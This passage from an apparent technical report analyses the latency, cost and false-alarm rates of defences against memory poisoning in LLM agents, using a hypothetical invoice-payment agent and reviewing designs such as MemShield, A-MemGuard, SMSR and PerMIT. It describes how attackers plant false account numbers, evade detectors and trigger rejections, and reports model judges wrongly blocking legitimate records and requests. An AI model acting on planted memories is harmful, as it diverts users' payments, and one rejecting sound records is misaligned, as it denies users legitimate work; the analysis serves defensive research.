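| Key service, one call after another | 80 ms | 4% |
| Key service, all eight calls at once | 10 ms | 0.5% |

Making the calls in parallel is an easy improvement, but if 1% of calls are slow, 7.7% of turns with eight calls still include a slow one. To keep that share below 1%, no more than 0.13% of calls may be slow, because 1 − 0.99^(1/8) is about 0.0013. The operator therefore needs to know how long the slowest call in 800 takes, which is a stricter measure than the 99th percentile usually used for tail latency.

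This calculation assumes that slow calls occur independently. In practice they may cluster, for instance when the key service is overloaded. Slow calls then affect fewer turns, but if the program makes its calls one after another, the waits within a turn add up.

### Saving time, and the risk it adds

**Batching** puts several operations into one request. The vendor Cosmian tested this on its own key service, with the client and server on the same machine. In Cosmian's *KMS Performance Comparison* (2026), one client completed 1,000 encryptions a second when it sent them singly and about 2,690 when it sent them in batches of ten. With four clients, the advantage shrank from 2.7 times to 1.5 times, presumably because the server's processor was already busy. Batching mainly reduces waiting, so it should help more over a real network. Cosmian didn't test batching with tags.

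AWS's service computes a tag for one message at a time, so eight separately tagged records need eight calls. A service that accepts batches should return a result for each record, because with only one result for the whole batch, a single altered record would make the program discard seven good ones.

The program can also batch signatures when it writes. Ouyang and Hou propose, but did not measure, a version that tags each record and signs once per group of N. With groups of 60, the invoice service would sign once a minute. This would save 59 local signatures a minute, or 1.6 ms of work, which isn't worth the trouble. It would also leave up to 59 of the newest records unsigned. Group signing makes sense only for agents that write far more often or sign remotely.

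**Caching a key** replaces most remote calls with local computation. AWS's HMAC keys stay inside the service, so the program uses a separate data key. It stores this key encrypted, asks the service to decrypt it, and keeps the decrypted key in memory for, say, an hour.

Caching can lead to extra key requests when a key expires. AWS's *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments* describes this problem at NICE Actimize, which makes software for fighting financial crime and encrypts millions of messages a day. Whenever a cached key expired, many threads (parts of the program running side by side) requested a new one at once, and each received a different key. The number of keys grew to nearly a third of the number of records, which made later caching less effective. The company changed its program so that one thread fetches the new key while the others wait or keep using the old one,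 and its key-service costs fell by 77%.

The invoice service is smaller. One or two reads arrive during a normal 10 ms refresh. If the refresh takes half a second, 80 reads arrive, and without coordination each would make its own call.

Anyone who can read the program's memory can read the cached key, and AWS recommends a shorter cache lifetime to limit this risk. But a thief who has copied the key can forge tags for as long as the program accepts that key, even after the program clears it from the cache.

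**Caching verified records** avoids verifying the same record repeatedly. The program should store a hash of the complete record and its code, and recompute the hash on each read. If it stored only the fact that record 88213 had passed, an attacker could change 4471 to 9902 and the altered record would still count as verified. Recomputing the hash takes about as long as checking a local HMAC tag, so the cache saves time only with signatures or a remote service. Hashes for all 10 million records would need 320 MB.

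If the cache already contains 90% of the records that the agent reads, remote calls fall from 160 to 16 a second, and the share of turns with a slow call drops from 7.7% to 0.8%. But 57% of turns include at least one record that isn't in the cache (1 − 0.9⁸), so the median wait per turn stays at 10 ms. The median falls only when the cache covers more than about 92% of reads.

A cached result can also become untrustworthy after it is stored. If the operator withdraws a stolen key, every cached result that depends on that key must be deleted too, or the program will continue to accept the thief's records.

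**Signing in the background** lets the agent answer before the new record is signed. This saves the invoice service 10 ms on the 5% of turns that write a record. Until the signature is ready, the program can't verify the record. If it rejects unsigned records, the agent may miss a customer's correction to the account number when the customer immediately asks for a payment. If it accepts them, an attacker can insert an unsigned record and make it look new.

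If the background process reads a record back from the database before signing it, an attacker may already have changed it, and the false version will then get a valid signature. To prevent this, the program should pass the original text, or its hash, directly to the signing process. It should also save the queue of records waiting to be signed, because a crash could otherwise leave some of them permanently unsigned.

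### Testing the delay under load

A load test for the invoice service should start with 10 million records and a log of the same size, because the steps that slow down as data grows run quickly in an empty store. The tester runs the same requests with the checks off and then on. Model call times vary by much more than 10 ms, so replacing the model with a fixed two-second wait helps in these runs. A final run with the real model shows whether customers would notice the added delay.

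The test should send requests at 20 turns a second even when earlier ones haven't finished. Cosmian's test clients each wait for an answer before sending the next request, which hides the queues that form in a real service. The server handled about 2,440 signature requests a second with four clients and no more with 16, so the average request must have taken four times as long, 6.6 ms instead of 1.6 ms. The tester can find this limit by raising the load in steps until throughput stops growing.

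The test also has to run long enough to capture rare slow calls. Webb and colleagues ran each operation 30 times, which is enough for a rough mean, but if 1% of calls are slow, 30 runs have only a 26% chance of including one. Ten minutes at 160 calls a second gives 96,000 calls, and the slowest 0.13% is about 120 of them. During that time the tester should restart the program and let a cached key expire, since both create bursts of calls. The test needs its own allowance at the key service because HMAC and encryption operations share a quota, according to AWS's *Request quotas*.

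Comparing latency with throughput before using any of the results can reveal errors. A client that waits for each answer before sending its next request can't complete more than one request per response time. Cosmian reports about 630 ms for verifying a P-256 signature, which would limit such a client to fewer than two verifications a second. Yet in its load test for signing and verifying, a single client completed 603 requests a second, or one every 1.7 ms. The 630 ms is probably a measurement error, or else the load test didn't verify anything. An operator who relied on the 630 ms figure would expect eight checks in a row to take five seconds.

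A quick result may also mean that the program skipped a check. The tester can count the verifications, which should total eight per turn without a cache. The tester can also add records with a changed account number, an invalid signature or no entry in the log. If any of these records reaches the prompt, the measured delay is too low.

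## Measuring the delay and cost of checks that judge content

Checks based on tags and signatures accept a false record if the agent wrote it. Checks that look at the text of records can catch some of these. The one that needs the least computation takes 59 microseconds, while the one that needs the most replaces one model call with ten.

### Rules and statistics

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of software security risks, publishes a free tool called Agent Memory Guard, which checks every read and write against fixed rules. It looks for phrases typical of prompt injection, for passwords and personal data, for changes to protected fields and for unusually large entries. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that the median check took 59 µs in the project's own benchmark of 55 cases. At that speed, the invoice service would spend 0.5 ms per turn checking its eight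 records and use about 1% of a processor core.

The guard caught 37 of 40 attacks. Two of the misses were access tokens slightly longer than the rule expects, and the third was a data structure of 58,913 bytes, just under the 64-kilobyte limit. Better rules would fix all three. A bigger gap for the invoice service is that none of the four attack categories covers plausible false statements. For example, "Harlow Print: pay to account ending 9902" contains no suspicious phrase and has a normal length, so it would probably pass. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, calls the rules "a first layer", and attackers can read them because they are published.

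The guard also flagged none of the benchmark's 15 harmless samples, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 15 samples is (1 − p)¹⁵, which is about 5% when p is 18%. The test so rules out only rates above about 18%, at 95% confidence. At 18%, the invoice service would wrongly flag about 15,600 of its 86,400 daily writes.

Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless samples without a false alarm. The invoice service writes that many records in 50 minutes, so its operator can have the guard log its decisions for a while before letting it block anything. Other tests suggest that simple rules rarely misfire on everyday text. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, ran eight injection patterns over 750 turns of ordinary conversation, and none matched. If the turns are independent, the upper limit is 0.4%.

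Statistical tests are slower than rules but still need no model call. *MEMSAD* (2026), which checks new records for anomalies before the program saves them, takes about 2 ms per write. At one write a second, this delay would barely affect the invoice service.

### A model call for each new record

A language model can judge wording that no rule covers. Bhowmik's write check sends each conversation turn to a model, which labels it "suspicious" or "benign". The program saves nothing from a turn labeled suspicious. The check added 1.5% to the agent's use of tokens, the word fragments by which providers charge. It blocked 3 of the 750 harmless turns, the same three each time Bhowmik repeated the test.

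MemLineage can also use a model on the write path, but to weight the links between a new record and the records that were in the agent's context. Its trust rule needs these weights, and Ouyang and Hou offer three ways to set them. The program can give every link the same weight, read the weights from the model's internal attention values, or ask a second model to judge each source's influence. Model providers rarely expose attention values, so an operator who uses a hosted model usually has to choose between equal weights and the second model.

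Equal weights require no computation, but in the earlier calculation they made 34% of the invoice service's new notes untrusted. The judge, which is meant to reduce that share, requires a model call on each write. Ouyang and Hou's sub-millisecond timings exclude this call. If the judge takes 2 seconds, a write takes about 9,400 times as long as the 213.6 µs they measured.

The invoice service can run this check on every write. At one write a second, it adds one judge call a second to the agent's own 20, provided that a single call rates all eight sources. The call can run after the agent has answered, so the customer doesn't wait for it. Until the judge has finished, the program should treat the new record as untrusted, because the agent could otherwise make a payment based on a poisoned note. The judge also has to read the attacker's text, so Ouyang and Hou package that text as data to make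 it harder for instructions inside it to influence the verdict.

### A model call for each record read

Moving the judge to the read path multiplies the model calls. Bhowmik's read check retrieves ten records for each question and asks a model about each one separately to decide whether to keep it. This added only 3.0% to the agent's tokens, because each call contains one short record and the reply is a single word. The percentage was also small because the agent already used many tokens turning conversation into memories, with about three turns to process for every question. It would be larger for a service that reads much more than it writes.

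Bhowmik doesn't report latency, but Louck gives roughly 2 seconds for one call to a judge of this kind. The invoice service would make eight calls per turn, or 160 a second. Even if the eight calls ran in parallel, the customer would wait 4 seconds instead of 2, and about 320 judge calls would be in progress at any moment alongside the agent's 40.

The test contained no attacks, so every dropped record was a false alarm. The judge dropped 2.2% of the records it checked, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one record. An outside reviewer examined 50 of these drops, and Bhowmik decided the four that the reviewer marked as unclear. The record's content gave any justification for the drop in only two of the 50 cases. Another 26 drops removed something relevant to the question, although only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

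Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed: the estimated difference was +0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +3.8. An operator who measured only accuracy would miss the harm the check does. If the invoice service lost legitimate reads at the same rate, it would lose about 304,000 a day. Those losses could matter more than a missing detail from an old conversation, because a missing account number can stop a payment.

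Bhowmik suggests giving the judge the question and the conversation the record came from, but hasn't tested this. The judge currently receives only the record, so its verdict should not change between reads. The program could call the judge once, when it writes the record, and save the verdict under the record's tag. This would cut the invoice service's calls from 160 a second to one, after a single pass over the 10 million records already stored. Judging a record each time it is read is worthwhile only if the judge uses information that wasn't available when the record was written, such as the question or the other records retrieved with it.

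An earlier version of the same study reported that the read check lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the protected agent had answered with a different model from the unprotected one. Changing the model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. An operator who compares results with and without a check should keep everything else the same, including the model.

### Looking at several records together

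Judging records one at a time can also miss some harm. In the *MemPoison* (2026) tests, judges and sanitising filters reduced the damage but did not prevent all of it, particularly when the harm came from several records retrieved together or did not occur until a trigger appeared. Two designs therefore compare the retrieved records with each other.

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, start with metadata because comparing it needs no model call. For each batch of retrieved records, the program computes three numbers between 0 and 1:

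- burst = pairs of records written close together in time ÷ all pairs
- writer overlap = 1 − (number of different writers ÷ number of records)
- context overlap = largest number of records with the same session or context tag ÷ number of records

In the paper's worked example, an attacker uses one account to plant three records in one session, two seconds apart. The agent retrieves them with one genuine record. Three of the six pairs of records are close in time, so the burst is 0.5. Two writers for four records give a writer overlap of 0.5, and the context overlap is 0.75. A formula fitted to earlier examples combines these three values into a score of 0.91. This is above the threshold of 0.78, so the program flags the batch without calling a model. If the score is below the threshold, a judge model rates how suspicious each record is, and the program flags the batch if the highest rating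 exceeds a second threshold.

Deshmukh and colleagues report 67.8% fewer judge calls than if the judge examined everything. The saving is largely due to the high share of poisoned batches in the test data, where each experiment used 60 poisoned batches and 30 clean ones. The metadata test caught 99% of the poisoned batches, and its threshold is set to flag 5% of clean ones, so it settled (59.4 + 1.5) ÷ 90, or about 68%, of all batches without the judge. The published algorithm sends every batch that the metadata test doesn't flag to the judge, although one slide describes clean batches as needing no model call. Nearly all batches in ordinary traffic are clean, so the invoice service would save about 5% of its judge calls, making 152 a second instead of 160.

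An operator who wants this protection can drop the judge and run the metadata test alone at almost no cost. Across the 48 experiments, the judge alone found 38% of the poisoned batches and the metadata test alone found 99%. The two together also found 99%, so adding the judge brought no visible gain in detection.

False alarms would remain a problem. The full design flagged 9.6% of clean batches on average, which would affect about 166,000 of the invoice service's turns a day. The advertised limit of 8.2% covers only the judge, and the metadata test adds false alarms of its own. Some legitimate habits also look like an attack. For example, a customer who enters the details of three suppliers in one session creates records with the same writer, session and approximate time.

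The design also assumes that at least two of the retrieved records are poisoned, so it wouldn't catch a single forged email about Harlow Print. An attacker who knows the rules can plant several records and disguise the connection between them. Using different accounts lowered detection to 73%, and evading all three measures lowered it to 47%.

### Checking for a consensus

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the conclusions the model draws from different records. It retrieves four records and asks the model to answer the question from each one separately. The model turns each answer into a short chain of reasoning. A judge then reads all the chains and marks those that are unsafe or don't fit the question and each other. The agent ignores the records behind the rejected chains. The program also saves the rejected reasoning as "lessons" and shows them to the agent as warnings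 when a similar task comes up.

On a benchmark of questions about health records, this raised the number of tokens from about 3,600 to 7,800. A simpler design, in which a model cleans the retrieved text before the agent reads it, used 8,000. Wei and colleagues give no latency, but we can estimate it from the order of the steps. The chains can run in parallel, but the judge has to wait for all of them and the agent has to wait for the judge. If each step takes 2 seconds, a turn of the invoice service would take 6 seconds instead of 2. Eight records would require eight calls for the chains and one for the judge, in addition to the agent's own. In a second version in the paper's appendix, the judge first writes a consensus and then compares each chain with it separately, which brings the total to 17 extra calls and adds another step.

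A-MemGuard reports cutting attack success by over 95%. That holds for the share of health-record tasks in which a poisoned record got past the check, which fell from 100% to about 2%. The share in which the attacker got the intended final result fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retrieval method. On general-knowledge questions, attack success in one configuration fell only from 48% to 43%.

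The effect on ordinary accuracy is also less clear than the paper's phrase "minimal utility cost" suggests. Across eight configurations, the change ranged from a gain of 14.1 points to a loss of 11.7. On average, accuracy rose 7.2 points on general-knowledge questions and fell 5.4 on health records. The health-record tests seem to have used 47 questions, since nearly all the attack rates are multiples of 1/47, so a loss of 11.7 points would be only five or six more wrong answers.

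Retrieving more records improves protection but raises the cost, because each record needs its own call. In one configuration, the attacker achieved the intended result in 42% of tasks when the agent retrieved two records, 36% with four and 4% with eight. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that tests an adapted version of A-MemGuard, skips the check when the agent retrieves only one record, because there is nothing to compare it with.

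A consensus can also be wrong if an attacker plants enough matching records to form the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails against FARMA for this reason. The check may also discard a correct record when a fact legitimately changes. If Harlow Print really does change banks, for example, seven old notes may support account 4471 while only one supports the new number.

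*SMSR* compares its method with what it calls an A-MemGuard-style check, which let 3.8% of 450 attacks succeed. That check is much simpler than A-MemGuard itself. The agent answers once with memory and once without it, and the program uses the answer without memory if the two disagree. The questions concerned the internal policies of an invented company, which a model can't know without its memory. The check would therefore probably reject true policies as readily as false ones, and few attacks would succeed against an agent with no memory either.

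### Answering several times from random samples

The repeated sampling that *SMSR* adds to its HMAC tags has four steps:

1. The program sets aside any records with an invalid tag and retrieves the 20 closest to the question from the rest.
2. It draws five of them at random and lets the model answer from those five alone. It does this five times, with a new draw each time.
3. A judge model labels each answer "correct", "malicious" or "neither".
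4. The program finds the most frequent label and returns the first answer that has it.

The program needs the judge because counting identical texts treats five paraphrases of "I don't know" as five different answers, while a planted figure tends to come back in the same words. In one run of 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded 14 times when the program counted identical texts and twice when it counted labels.

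The method comes with an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. Suppose one of the 20 candidates is poisoned. A draw of five contains it with probability 5/20, or 0.25. In the worst case, every answer based on such a draw is malicious. The attacker needs at least three malicious answers out of five, so the limit is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 0.104, or 10.4%.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five draws contain the poisoned record. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. When the agent wrote the false note itself after an attacker's query, its success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3% in 150 trials.

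The published procedure doesn't quite match this limit. With three possible labels, two malicious answers can tie with two answers of another kind. If the malicious label wins such ties, the attacker needs only two malicious answers, and the limit rises to 36.7%. An implementer can avoid this by requiring three matching labels and giving no answer otherwise.

The limit also depends on how many records are poisoned and how many are drawn. With two poisoned records among the 20 candidates, the limit is 40.2%, and the program would need 39 candidates to bring it below 10%. The invoice service puts eight records into a prompt. Drawing eight out of 20 would give a limit of 31.7% even with only one poisoned record, so the service would have to retrieve 32 candidates to bring the limit back to 10.4%.

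Generating five answers and five verdicts takes ten model calls per query instead of one. *SMSR* estimates that latency doubles if all the answers run in parallel, followed by all the verdicts in parallel, which means 4 seconds for the invoice service. More runs lower the limit without adding sequential steps, but they add calls and make it more likely that at least one will be slow. The last column assumes that 5% of calls are slow, independently of each other.

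| Runs | Model calls per turn | Calls per second, invoice service | Attack limit, one poisoned record | Turns that wait for a slow answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 200 | 10.4% | 23% |
| 7 | 14 | 280 | 7.1% | 30% |
| 11 | 22 | 440 | 3.4% | 43% |

The verdicts can also be slow. With five runs, 40% of turns include at least one slow call among the ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But the program can stop waiting once three labels match, because the other two can't change the result. If all the labels would match, as they often should when nobody is attacking, only 0.8% of turns have to wait for a slow call. Starting with three runs and adding two only when the labels differ would also reduce the calls from ten to six on turns where the labels match, although turns that need the extra runs would take longer.

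*SMSR* tested an agent that only answers questions, but an agent that uses tools needs one more precaution. If five runs of the invoice agent could each call the payment tool, Harlow Print might get paid five times, so the program has to collect the proposed payments, take the vote and then carry out at most one of them.

The labels are a problem in practice because the judge must be able to tell a malicious answer from a correct one. Each test scenario came with both answers, which a live service wouldn't have. For payments, the program could compare the proposed account numbers instead, which would also remove the five judge calls.

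The most serious drawback is that the vote is as likely to filter out a lone true record as a lone false one. If only one note contains Harlow Print's account number, that note also appears in a quarter of the draws, and it reaches three or more of the five runs only 10.4% of the time. In the other turns, most runs would have no account number. The attack success rate doesn't show this, because an agent that answers "I don't know" counts as protected.

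*SMSR* reports that accuracy on clean questions fell from 90% to 85%. If its 80 accuracy trials were split evenly over the four configurations, that difference is one answer out of 20. The test can't have depended much on single records, because each of the ten notes in its store appeared in half of the draws and would have reached a majority of runs only half the time. Repeated sampling suits knowledge that many records support, but not details such as account numbers, which an agent may have stored only once.

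### Whether the expense is negligible

*SMSR* argues that ten calls per query cost roughly $0.001, which is negligible compared with the cost of a successful attack when each query represents a business decision. But the paper's own totals, about $2 for 3,160 calls, work out to $0.00063 per call, or about $0.0063 for ten.

The lower figure comes to $1,728 a day for the invoice service. At the higher one, the nine extra calls per turn cost about $9,800 a day, or $3.6 million a year. The table applies the same price per call to the other checks. This overstates the cost of judges that read only one short record, but the table still shows how much the cost depends on where a check runs.

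| Check | Extra calls per second | Extra waiting per turn | Extra cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, or MemShield's metadata test alone | 0 | Under 1 ms | Almost nothing |
| Judge on each write | 1 | None, if it runs after the answer | $55 |
| MemShield with its judge | 152 | 2 s | $8,300 |
| Judge on each record read | 160 | 2 s | $8,700 |
| A-MemGuard, single judge call | 180 | 4 s | $9,800 |
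| Repeated sampling, five runs | 180 | 2 s | $9,800 |

Whether $9,800 a day is negligible depends on how often the service is attacked. Suppose a successful attack costs $10,000 and repeated sampling lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points, as in the test where the agent wrote the note itself. Each attempt then costs $6,000 less on average, so the method pays for itself if the service faces at least 1.6 serious attempts a day. There are no published figures on how many attempts a service like this should expect.

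*SMSR* also assumes that every query is a business decision. Most turns of the invoice service are routine, such as questions about a due date. If one turn in a hundred proposes a payment and the program runs the ten calls only on those turns, the cost falls to about $109 a day. One attempt every 55 days would justify the bill for model calls, but the vote would still hold up most payments whose account number is stored in a single record. Louck's gate, which decides by a record's origin, takes 1.3 µs per decision and makes no model call, so for payments, labelling origins correctly is a better use of the operator's effort.

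## Deciding what happens to a record that fails its check

When a check rejects a record, the program still has to finish the turn. It can leave the record out, show it to the model with a warning, hold back a payment or ask the customer. The best choice depends on how likely the record is to be sound and what the agent is about to do with it.

### Why a sound record can fail

A tag or signature fails whenever the text the program checks differs in any way from the text it signed. Tampering can cause this, but so can ordinary accidents. For example, record 88213 gives its time as 09:14. If the database starts returning 09:14:00 after an update, the record means the same but its tag no longer matches. This is one reason Ouyang and Hou allow only one encoding of each record.

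The pattern of failures often points to the cause:

| Cause | Likely pattern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged storage | A few unrelated records | Restore an intact copy |
| Changed encoding | Every record older than a software update | Check again with the old encoding, then sign again |
| Edit outside the signed path, such as an employee correcting a typo in the database | Records from one script or one person | Confirm the edit, then sign the new text |
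| Replaced key | Every record from one writer before a certain date | Check with the old key |
| Tampering | Records worth changing, such as account numbers | Hold the records and investigate |

If many records fail at once and an operator responds by signing every record again, the operator will also sign any changes an attacker made. Only records that pass the check with the old encoding or the old key are safe to sign again automatically.

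Checks that judge content give much weaker evidence than a failed tag, which proves that something differs. A judge model may reject a harmless sentence, as it did in nearly all the rejections that Bhowmik's reviewer examined.

### How many turns a small error rate affects

Suppose a check wrongly rejects 0.1% of the records it reads. Each turn of the invoice service reads eight records, so 0.8% of turns (1 − 0.999⁸) lose at least one, or about 13,800 turns a day. The table assumes that failures are independent and that one turn in a hundred proposes a payment.

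| False rejections per record | Turns affected | Turns a day | Payments a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1,380 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 13,800 | 138 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 133,500 | 1,335 |
| 2.2% | 16.3% | 281,700 | 2,817 |

The last row uses the rate for Bhowmik's judge on the read path. With ten memories per question, independent failures would have affected 20% of questions, but only 14.9% were affected because rejected memories tended to come up for the same questions. The affected questions lost about 1.5 memories each.

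The judge also rejected the same memories repeatedly, 2.4 times each on average. For a customer, this is worse than a random fault, which would probably not recur on the next attempt. If the check rejects the only note with Harlow Print's account number, it may reject that note every time the agent handles a Harlow Print invoice.

### How an attacker can cause rejections

An attacker who has the database password but no key can't insert account 9902 with a valid tag. They can still change one character of the note about account 4471, which will make the program drop the note. If the store still holds an older note with a valid tag and Harlow Print's previous account, the agent may rely on that one. Someone who controls the old account could then receive the payment without anyone forging a tag.

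The attacker can also aim to disrupt the agent. If they damage 10% of the records, 57% of turns lose at least one record, although the agent keeps answering. Lin and colleagues list access to legitimate memory as a separate security objective and warn that aggressive filtering can reduce that access.

Someone with enough database access to damage records could also delete them, so dropping damaged records gives them little extra power. Rejections that an outsider can trigger are more worrying. With the lineage rule at full weights, a note inherits distrust from any untrusted email that is in the prompt when the agent writes the note. Someone with no access to the store could therefore make many good notes unusable for payments by sending a stream of junk mail.

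Shared memory has a similar weakness, because a malicious user can reject every entry. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) doesn't delete an entry after one rejection, but flags it and sends it to a panel of up to 31 later users. Twelve rejections remove the entry and 20 acceptances clear it. Until then, users can still use the entry if they confirm it themselves.

Suppose one member of the panel rejects everything and each of the 30 honest members wrongly rejects a good entry 10% of the time. If their verdicts are independent, the panel removes a good entry in about one dispute in 11,000. If a single rejection were enough, the honest members alone would remove 96% of good entries (1 − 0.9³⁰). However, a panel works only for knowledge that many people can judge, and perhaps only one customer knows Harlow Print's account number.

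For private records, the program can hold any payment in a turn where a retrieved record has failed its tag check, instead of falling back on an older note. At a false rejection rate of 0.1%, this delays about 138 payments a day. An attacker can still cause delays but can't get the money sent to the old account this way.

The operator should also set an alarm on the number of rejections. At a rejection rate of 0.1%, the invoice service would reject about 10 records a minute. If an attacker damaged 1% of the store, it would reject more than 100 a minute, so an alarm set at 30 a minute would go off almost at once. The alarm would miss an attack on a single record, so someone needs to review each failed tag on payment details individually.

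### The possible responses

| Response | What the agent can still do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the record | Anything that doesn't need it | The agent relies on an older record |
| Quarantine it, out of the agent's reach, until someone has examined it | The same | Nobody examines it |
| Admit it with a warning label | Read and quote it | The model ignores the label |
| Block only sensitive actions | Answer questions, but not pay | The customer acts on a false answer |
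| Ask the user | Everything, after a delay | The user approves without looking |
| Retry without the record | Finish the task, if the record was incidental | The model proposes the same action again |
| Replace the untrusted value | Pay, using a value from a trusted source | The trusted source is out of date |

Quarantine suits a record with an invalid tag or signature. A warning label isn't enough, because the text may contain instructions that influence the agent's answers, and the fields naming the writer and trust level are as doubtful as the text. Ouyang and Hou drop such a record before the model sees it and log the event. When a record is missing from the Merkle log, they describe only dropping it, but an operator would want to know about that too.

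A record with a valid signature but an untrusted origin can still go to the model, because the gate restricts what the record can be used to justify. MemLineage wraps each record in markers that show its trust level. The gate reads those markers directly and doesn't rely on the model to report which records it used.

### Withholding memory or blocking actions

Ouyang and Hou compared these approaches on four legitimate workflows. In two, the agent sends an email based on either a note the user saved or a later note derived from a trusted one. In the other two, it answers a question using an outside document or a summary of one.

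Withholding all stored memory stopped all three attacks in the scripted tests, but also stopped all four workflows. MemLineage stopped the attacks and let the workflows run. A blunter rule that blocks every sensitive action while untrusted text is in the prompt did too, but none of the four workflows needed a sensitive action then.

Ouyang and Hou therefore added 13 legitimate actions in mixed contexts, such as paying a trusted bill when the prompt also contains an unrelated outside note. The actions covered bank transfers, emails, file access and web requests. The blunt rule blocked all 13. A gate that checked each parameter separately, such as the recipient and the amount, allowed nine to complete and kept out the attacker's value in all 13. The other four presumably had no trusted source for the value the agent needed.

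Both zeros follow from the rules. A task that depends on memory can't work without it, and a rule that blocks every mixed context will block all 13 examples. The tests confirm the logic, but they don't show how often such cases occur in a real service.

Tests on live models support this. Jiang and colleagues ran Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a malicious email plants a memory that later makes the agent leak private data. One defence they tested blocks outgoing tools as soon as a session has read untrusted material. With a standard retrieval memory, it lowered the average score on seven kinds of legitimate task from 68–99% to 47–67%, depending on the model. Each of the four models failed completely on at least one kind of task.

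The blunt rule can also fail through a programming error. In the version Jiang and colleagues examined, the email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one component, but the mark never reached the component that guarded outgoing mail. With one model, two of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two memory set-ups.

MemLineage's strict mode blocks sensitive actions based on notes without a recorded source. It would therefore block one of the four legitimate workflows, the email based on the user's own note. Ouyang and Hou worked this out from the mode's rules without running it. Recording the user's message as the note's trusted source avoids the block.

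### Retrying or replacing the value

Blocking a payment to the attacker still leaves the supplier unpaid. In the banking test where the model treated all tool output as reliable, Ouyang and Hou also counted how often the user's task was completed.

| Response | Attacker succeeded | User's task completed | Calls blocked | Calls repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
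| Refuse the call | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Remove the untrusted text and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 | 0 |
| Replace the untrusted value | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 | 4 |

The six cases are three tasks with two attacks each, so they are too few and too similar to show which response completes more tasks in general. The number of blocked calls differed because the model often tried the same payment again after the program removed the untrusted text.

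The thirty-one blocked calls average about five per case. If the invoice service has to make another 2-second model call for each one, the customer waits an extra 10 seconds. If the service retried only once before asking the customer, the question would appear after about 2 seconds.

To replace a value, the program looks for a trusted source for the same parameter. If the agent proposes paying account 9902 and a trusted bill lists 4471, the program changes only the account number and logs both sources. If it finds no trusted value, it blocks the payment.

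In a separate run without the instruction to trust tool output, replacement completed five of the six cases and retrying completed four. Plain refusal completed four according to the results section but two according to the discussion, so replacement's advantage over refusal is uncertain. The test supplied the correct bill details, which a live service would have to get from a source such as a supplier register.

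Replacing a record without telling the customer is dangerous if the register is out of date. If Harlow Print has changed banks, the program could replace the correct new account number with the old one. The invoice service should therefore show the customer both account numbers before paying.

### Asking the user

PerMIT trusts only values that the user typed or explicitly confirmed. The main agent can't read anything else in memory, so it works with placeholders while a separate model without tools searches the untrusted records. Before the agent can use an untrusted value, a gate shows the user the exact value, its source and the user's original request. Jiang and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that no untrusted value reaches a sensitive tool without confirmation.

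The proof doesn't cover whether the decision at the gate is right. On Trojan Hippo, Jiang and colleagues compared an ideal user, who always decides correctly, with models that decide automatically. The ranges cover seven agent models.

| Who decides at the gate | Average score on legitimate tasks | Legitimate requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal user | 89–98% | 0% |
| The agent's own model | 83–95% | 3–14% |
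| Qwen-3.5-2B, a small model | 78–96% | 9–34% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, a slightly larger one | 71–94% | 5–32% |

No attack succeeded with any of these deciders. However, a gate that accepted everything also kept the attack success rate at or below 10% on the four models tested with it. The zero success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the models detect a planted value.

The effect on legitimate work is clearer. In the detailed counts for three of the agent models, the gate made about one decision per test task. If the invoice service made one decision for each of its 17,280 daily payments, false rejection rates of 3–34% would delay between 520 and 5,900 legitimate payments a day.

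A real user may reject fewer legitimate requests than a small model, but answering each question takes time, and people who see many questions may stop reading them. Jiang and colleagues did not measure human users' response times or mistakes.

PerMIT reduces the number of questions by storing each approval and reusing it for the same value and tool. If one payment in twenty went to an account the customer hadn't approved before, customers of the invoice service would answer 864 questions a day in total instead of 17,280. But the approval isn't tied to a supplier, an amount or a date. A customer who approves account 9902 for one small bill has also approved it for a later payment meant for Harlow Print.

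Louck's rule avoids this by making each approval valid for only one payment, but this means many more questions. As a compromise, the invoice service could store the supplier and account number together and ask again when that combination is new.

Users can also share approvals. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing lowered the average number of approvals per user from about 6.2 to 3.9. The simulation assigned reviewers fixed error rates. Sharing suits general knowledge better than private account numbers.

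### Setting a trust threshold

Some designs give each record a trust score and reject those that score below a threshold. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this on an agent that answers questions about patients. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines a model's assessment with checks for dangerous code, suspicious phrases and wrong answers. The attacker tried to make the agent store notes that redirect one patient's identifier to another patient's data.

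With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected all 23 candidate records, including legitimate ones, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold carefully, but their results show the limits of calibration. In both runs, every rejected record scored 0.4 or less and every accepted one scored 1.0, so any threshold between those values would have produced the same decisions. No threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned records from the 28 legitimate ones accepted with them, because they all scored 1.0.

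These runs don't give a usable false rejection rate either, because the test traffic was mostly attacks and the paper doesn't report how many of the rejected records were legitimate. The score also used the correct answers from the test data, which a live service wouldn't have.

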